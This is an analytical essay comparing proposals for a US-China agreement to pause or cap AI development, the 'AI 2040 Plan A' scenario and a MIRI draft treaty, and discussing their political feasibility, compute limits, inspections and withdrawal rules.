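Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the text, describes the sequence in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). In the late 2020s (2029 in the scenario), the two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, locate the existing ones and move them to data centres that both can inspect. According to *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, they also stop all new training runs while they negotiate the terms for resuming. Companies resume training in the early 2030s, with their algorithms open to everyone, and both governments raise a shared ceiling on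 AI's capabilities at the same rate.

They pause again in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the most brilliant humans. They keep these systems in guarded data centres and use them to work out how to make stronger AI safe. If that succeeds, around 2040 they give AI the final say over a few dangerous decisions, such as launching nuclear weapons, and development of superintelligence begins.

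Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want to stop much earlier. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the full text of a draft treaty that would ban any training run using more than 10²⁴ computing operations. That limit is slightly below what developers had already used for some of the strong models of 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors.

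| | Plan A | Scher and colleagues' draft |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed first | Joint control of chips, inspections and a temporary stop to training | A ban on large training runs, control of chips and limits on research |
| Left for later | Terms for resuming, increases in the ceiling and the decision to build superintelligence | Technical annexes and the decision to allow superintelligence |
| What starts the duties | The agreement starts the first pause, and a level of capability starts the second | Entry into force, with 120 days to register chips and move them to declared sites |
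| What the parties can change | The capability ceiling and which kinds of research to ban | The limits on training, chips and research, and the treaty itself if the United States and China both agree |
| Planned length | About 11 years from the agreement to superintelligence | Unlimited, with a review every three years |

Scher and colleagues reject waiting until AI is closer to being dangerous, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once such a model exists, governments have to control how people run it as well as how they train new ones, which requires more intrusive inspections. During the wait, chips also spread to more places, and governments may build secret data centres.

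Plan A takes the opposite risk by allowing AI to advance for several years under inspection. One reason it gives is that the agreement will probably not last. Astral Codex Ten notes that the main nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia lasted about three decades, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. The plan also assumes that China could hide 1.5 percent of its chips, which might be enough to build superintelligence in somewhat more than a decade.

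Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that the authors see about a 48 percent chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. If the annual risk were constant, the cumulative risk would reach 51 percent over the 11 years Plan A needs, 73 percent over 20 years and 86 percent over 30 (own calculation). A longer pause therefore makes sense only if the extra safety research is worth the greater chance of a sudden return to racing.

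Scher and colleagues accept that bet because they doubt that five years would be enough to make superintelligence safe. In a discussion of the plan, a member of the AI Futures Project team wrote that a longer pause might be better than Plan A. The two sides disagree mostly about how hard the safety problem is and how long governments would cooperate, neither of which they can measure.

### Would the United States and China sign?

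Neither timetable relies much on a veil of uncertainty. In Plan A, the United States has a clear lead in 2029, and China signs because it is losing and would benefit from an enforced tie. *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A* infers that a treaty would be harder to reach if the United States lost its lead. The United States signs because it fears losing control of AI, much like the leader in Roussel and colleagues' model of a shared danger.

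Plan A assumes that American leaders will recognise that danger and act on it. Semafor compares it to "a fairy tale" in which leaders set aside politics and greed. According to Friedman, individual authors give the plan a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening. He objects that a scenario meant to test a policy should not assume the political change the policy depends on. The plan can still show what governments could do with an agreement, but it provides little evidence that they would make one.

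American companies also have an attractive alternative to an agreement, which is to extend their lead. Anthropic argues that tighter export controls and action against the copying of American models could put the United States and its allies 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. It says this lead would also help efforts to discuss safety with Chinese experts. But a government that expects its lead to grow has a reason to put off an agreement that would leave the two sides level.

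Leicht's *The Early Death of International AI Governance* argues that these incentives make a preventive treaty almost impossible. The United States can regulate its own companies without a treaty and wants little from other countries on AI. A treaty would also require the United States and China to let outsiders see secrets about their best models. Smaller countries know less about AI and have little influence over either country.

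Governments also disagree about how important AI is. As evidence, Leicht cites an American plan that sorted countries into three tiers and gave only the top tier unlimited access to the best chips. He argues that countries that understood the stakes would have bargained hard over their tier, but most barely reacted.

Leicht's most original argument is that governments might change their minds before signing, even if their negotiators found terms that suited everyone. Talks could begin with job losses and end with military power. By then, presidents would have taken over from the technical officials and would distrust what those officials had agreed. He sees this pattern in the EU's AI Act, which almost failed once AI became politically important.

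He therefore expects governments to act only after something goes wrong, through narrow, hurried deals. His example is the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which halted a shipbuilding race once Britain could no longer afford to compete and the United States had little need for more ships. Chatham House also expects lasting rules to come only after a crisis, but it cites Leicht on a related point, so the two views are not fully independent.

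### What Leicht's argument leaves open

The ozone treaty shows that preventive agreements are possible and need not take long. Formal talks began in December 1986 and ended nine months later, while scientists still disagreed about what was causing the hole over Antarctica. The first START treaty on nuclear weapons took nine years of intermittent talks and another three years to enter into force. The ozone negotiators had an easier task than AI negotiators would, because few companies made the chemicals, substitutes were within reach, and nobody expected the chemicals to bring global dominance.

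Waiting for a crisis is also a poor strategy if the crisis cannot be undone. The naval powers could scrap dozens of warships under the 1922 treaty, but governments cannot recall an AI model that somebody has stolen or published. Scher and colleagues think losing control of superintelligence would probably mean human extinction. Leicht himself warns that negotiators who wait until everyone understands AI may start too late.

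The two sides agree more about preparation than they seem to, since both want proposals written before leaders need them. Leicht wants experts to draft short proposals that leaders can use separately at a late-night crisis meeting. He worries that hurried leaders could otherwise repeat the mistakes of the Treaty of Versailles. Scher and colleagues say the political will for their treaty does not yet exist, and they want the treaty ready for when it does. Its 15 linked articles would be hard to use at a crisis meeting, but leaders could use some parts on their own, such as the inventory of chips.

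Changing opinions are a bigger problem for a treaty that sets detailed terms than for one that sets a procedure. A treaty that fixes a limit on computing power can lose support as soon as one government decides that AI is more valuable than it thought. If the treaty establishes who measures the danger and how the limit changes, the parties have less to renegotiate. But they still have to trust the procedure, and a government that has become much more ambitious may reject it too.

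### What governments have agreed so far

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI in May 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union were among the first to sign it that September. The treaty requires its parties to ensure that AI use respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it does not limit how capable AI may become. It takes effect about three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council members. A year after it opened for signature, too few had ratified it.

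The convention needs far fewer ratifications than the test-ban treaty to take effect, and no single country can block it. Its slow start is therefore due more to the time governments take to ratify than to any one government's refusal. Even a modest treaty can spend more than a year waiting for ratifications, and the leading models would change several times in that period.

The United Nations (UN) has set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI. Chatham House doubts the UN can act quickly or overrule powerful members. China wants a new global body for AI cooperation, and its top diplomat said in June 2026 that Beijing was speeding up the body's creation, according to Semafor. Leicht expects any proposal led by China to fail without equally strong American support.

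The United States and China agreed in 2024 to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between their presidents, the American government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for dealing with AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The next exchange was due by November. China's statement uses a broader name, the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", which may reflect a different idea of what the talks are for.

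The announcement is some evidence against Leicht, who had earlier seen little American interest in AI diplomacy. But the two countries agreed to talk, which is much easier than agreeing to stop. Scher and colleagues sketch six stages leading to their treaty, without dates. Countries set up secure channels between officials in the second stage, negotiate limits on training in the third, and start applying those limits in the fourth.

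### Agreeing early without fixing the rules too soon

Signing early would do little to hide which of the two countries is likely to be ahead, because their ranking changes slowly. It would help more by letting preparation start sooner. Astral Codex Ten reports that equipment for monitoring data centres would take one or two years to develop, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure controls built into chips could take two to five years. If governments begin this work only after a crisis, they may agree on a limit within days and then wait years before they can check compliance.

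Chip inventories, trial inspections and an incident channel are therefore good subjects for an early agreement. They would be useful under almost any later limit and would reduce the leader's advantage only slightly. But they could reveal secrets, so the first inspections would have to be narrow.

Fixing a numerical limit early is riskier. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If that continued, then by the first review, after three years, a training run at the limit of 10²⁴ operations would achieve as much as one 27 times larger did at the start (own calculation). The draft agreement also lets people keep up to 16 advanced chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. To give the same protection after three years, that allowance would have to fall below one chip.

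The draft tries to prevent this by also restricting research. In an emergency, the head of its technical body can tighten a limit immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both the United States and China approve it. Either country can therefore keep an outdated limit by withholding approval. It would be safer to reverse the default so that a deadlock tightens the limit. For example, the limit could fall by two thirds each year unless both countries voted to keep it (own illustration).

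Plan A's ceiling already works more like this, because it rises only when both countries raise it. A ceiling on capability also doesn't loosen as algorithms improve. But nobody can be sure before training a model what it will be able to do, so a developer might discover only after training that it had broken the rule. A limit on computing power can stop a training run before it starts, and tests of finished models can show whether the limit is still low enough. The draft treaty provides for such tests, which makes its numbers easier to correct than they first appear.

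The ten-year grace period that the Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries would be much too long for AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Poorer countries could instead get access to approved AI systems from the first day, which would give them a reason to join without letting them build dangerous ones. The treaty should also be able to start once the United States, China and the main chip-making countries have ratified it, because requiring 44 named countries to ratify would give too many governments a veto.

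An agreement that can adapt still needs rules for what happens if a country leaves. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and then built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require a country to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips before leaving. Plan A would instead have China build its new data centres in Canada and the United States build its own in Mongolia, where each country's rival could seize them if the deal collapsed. The owner would be expected to destroy its chips before they could be seized.
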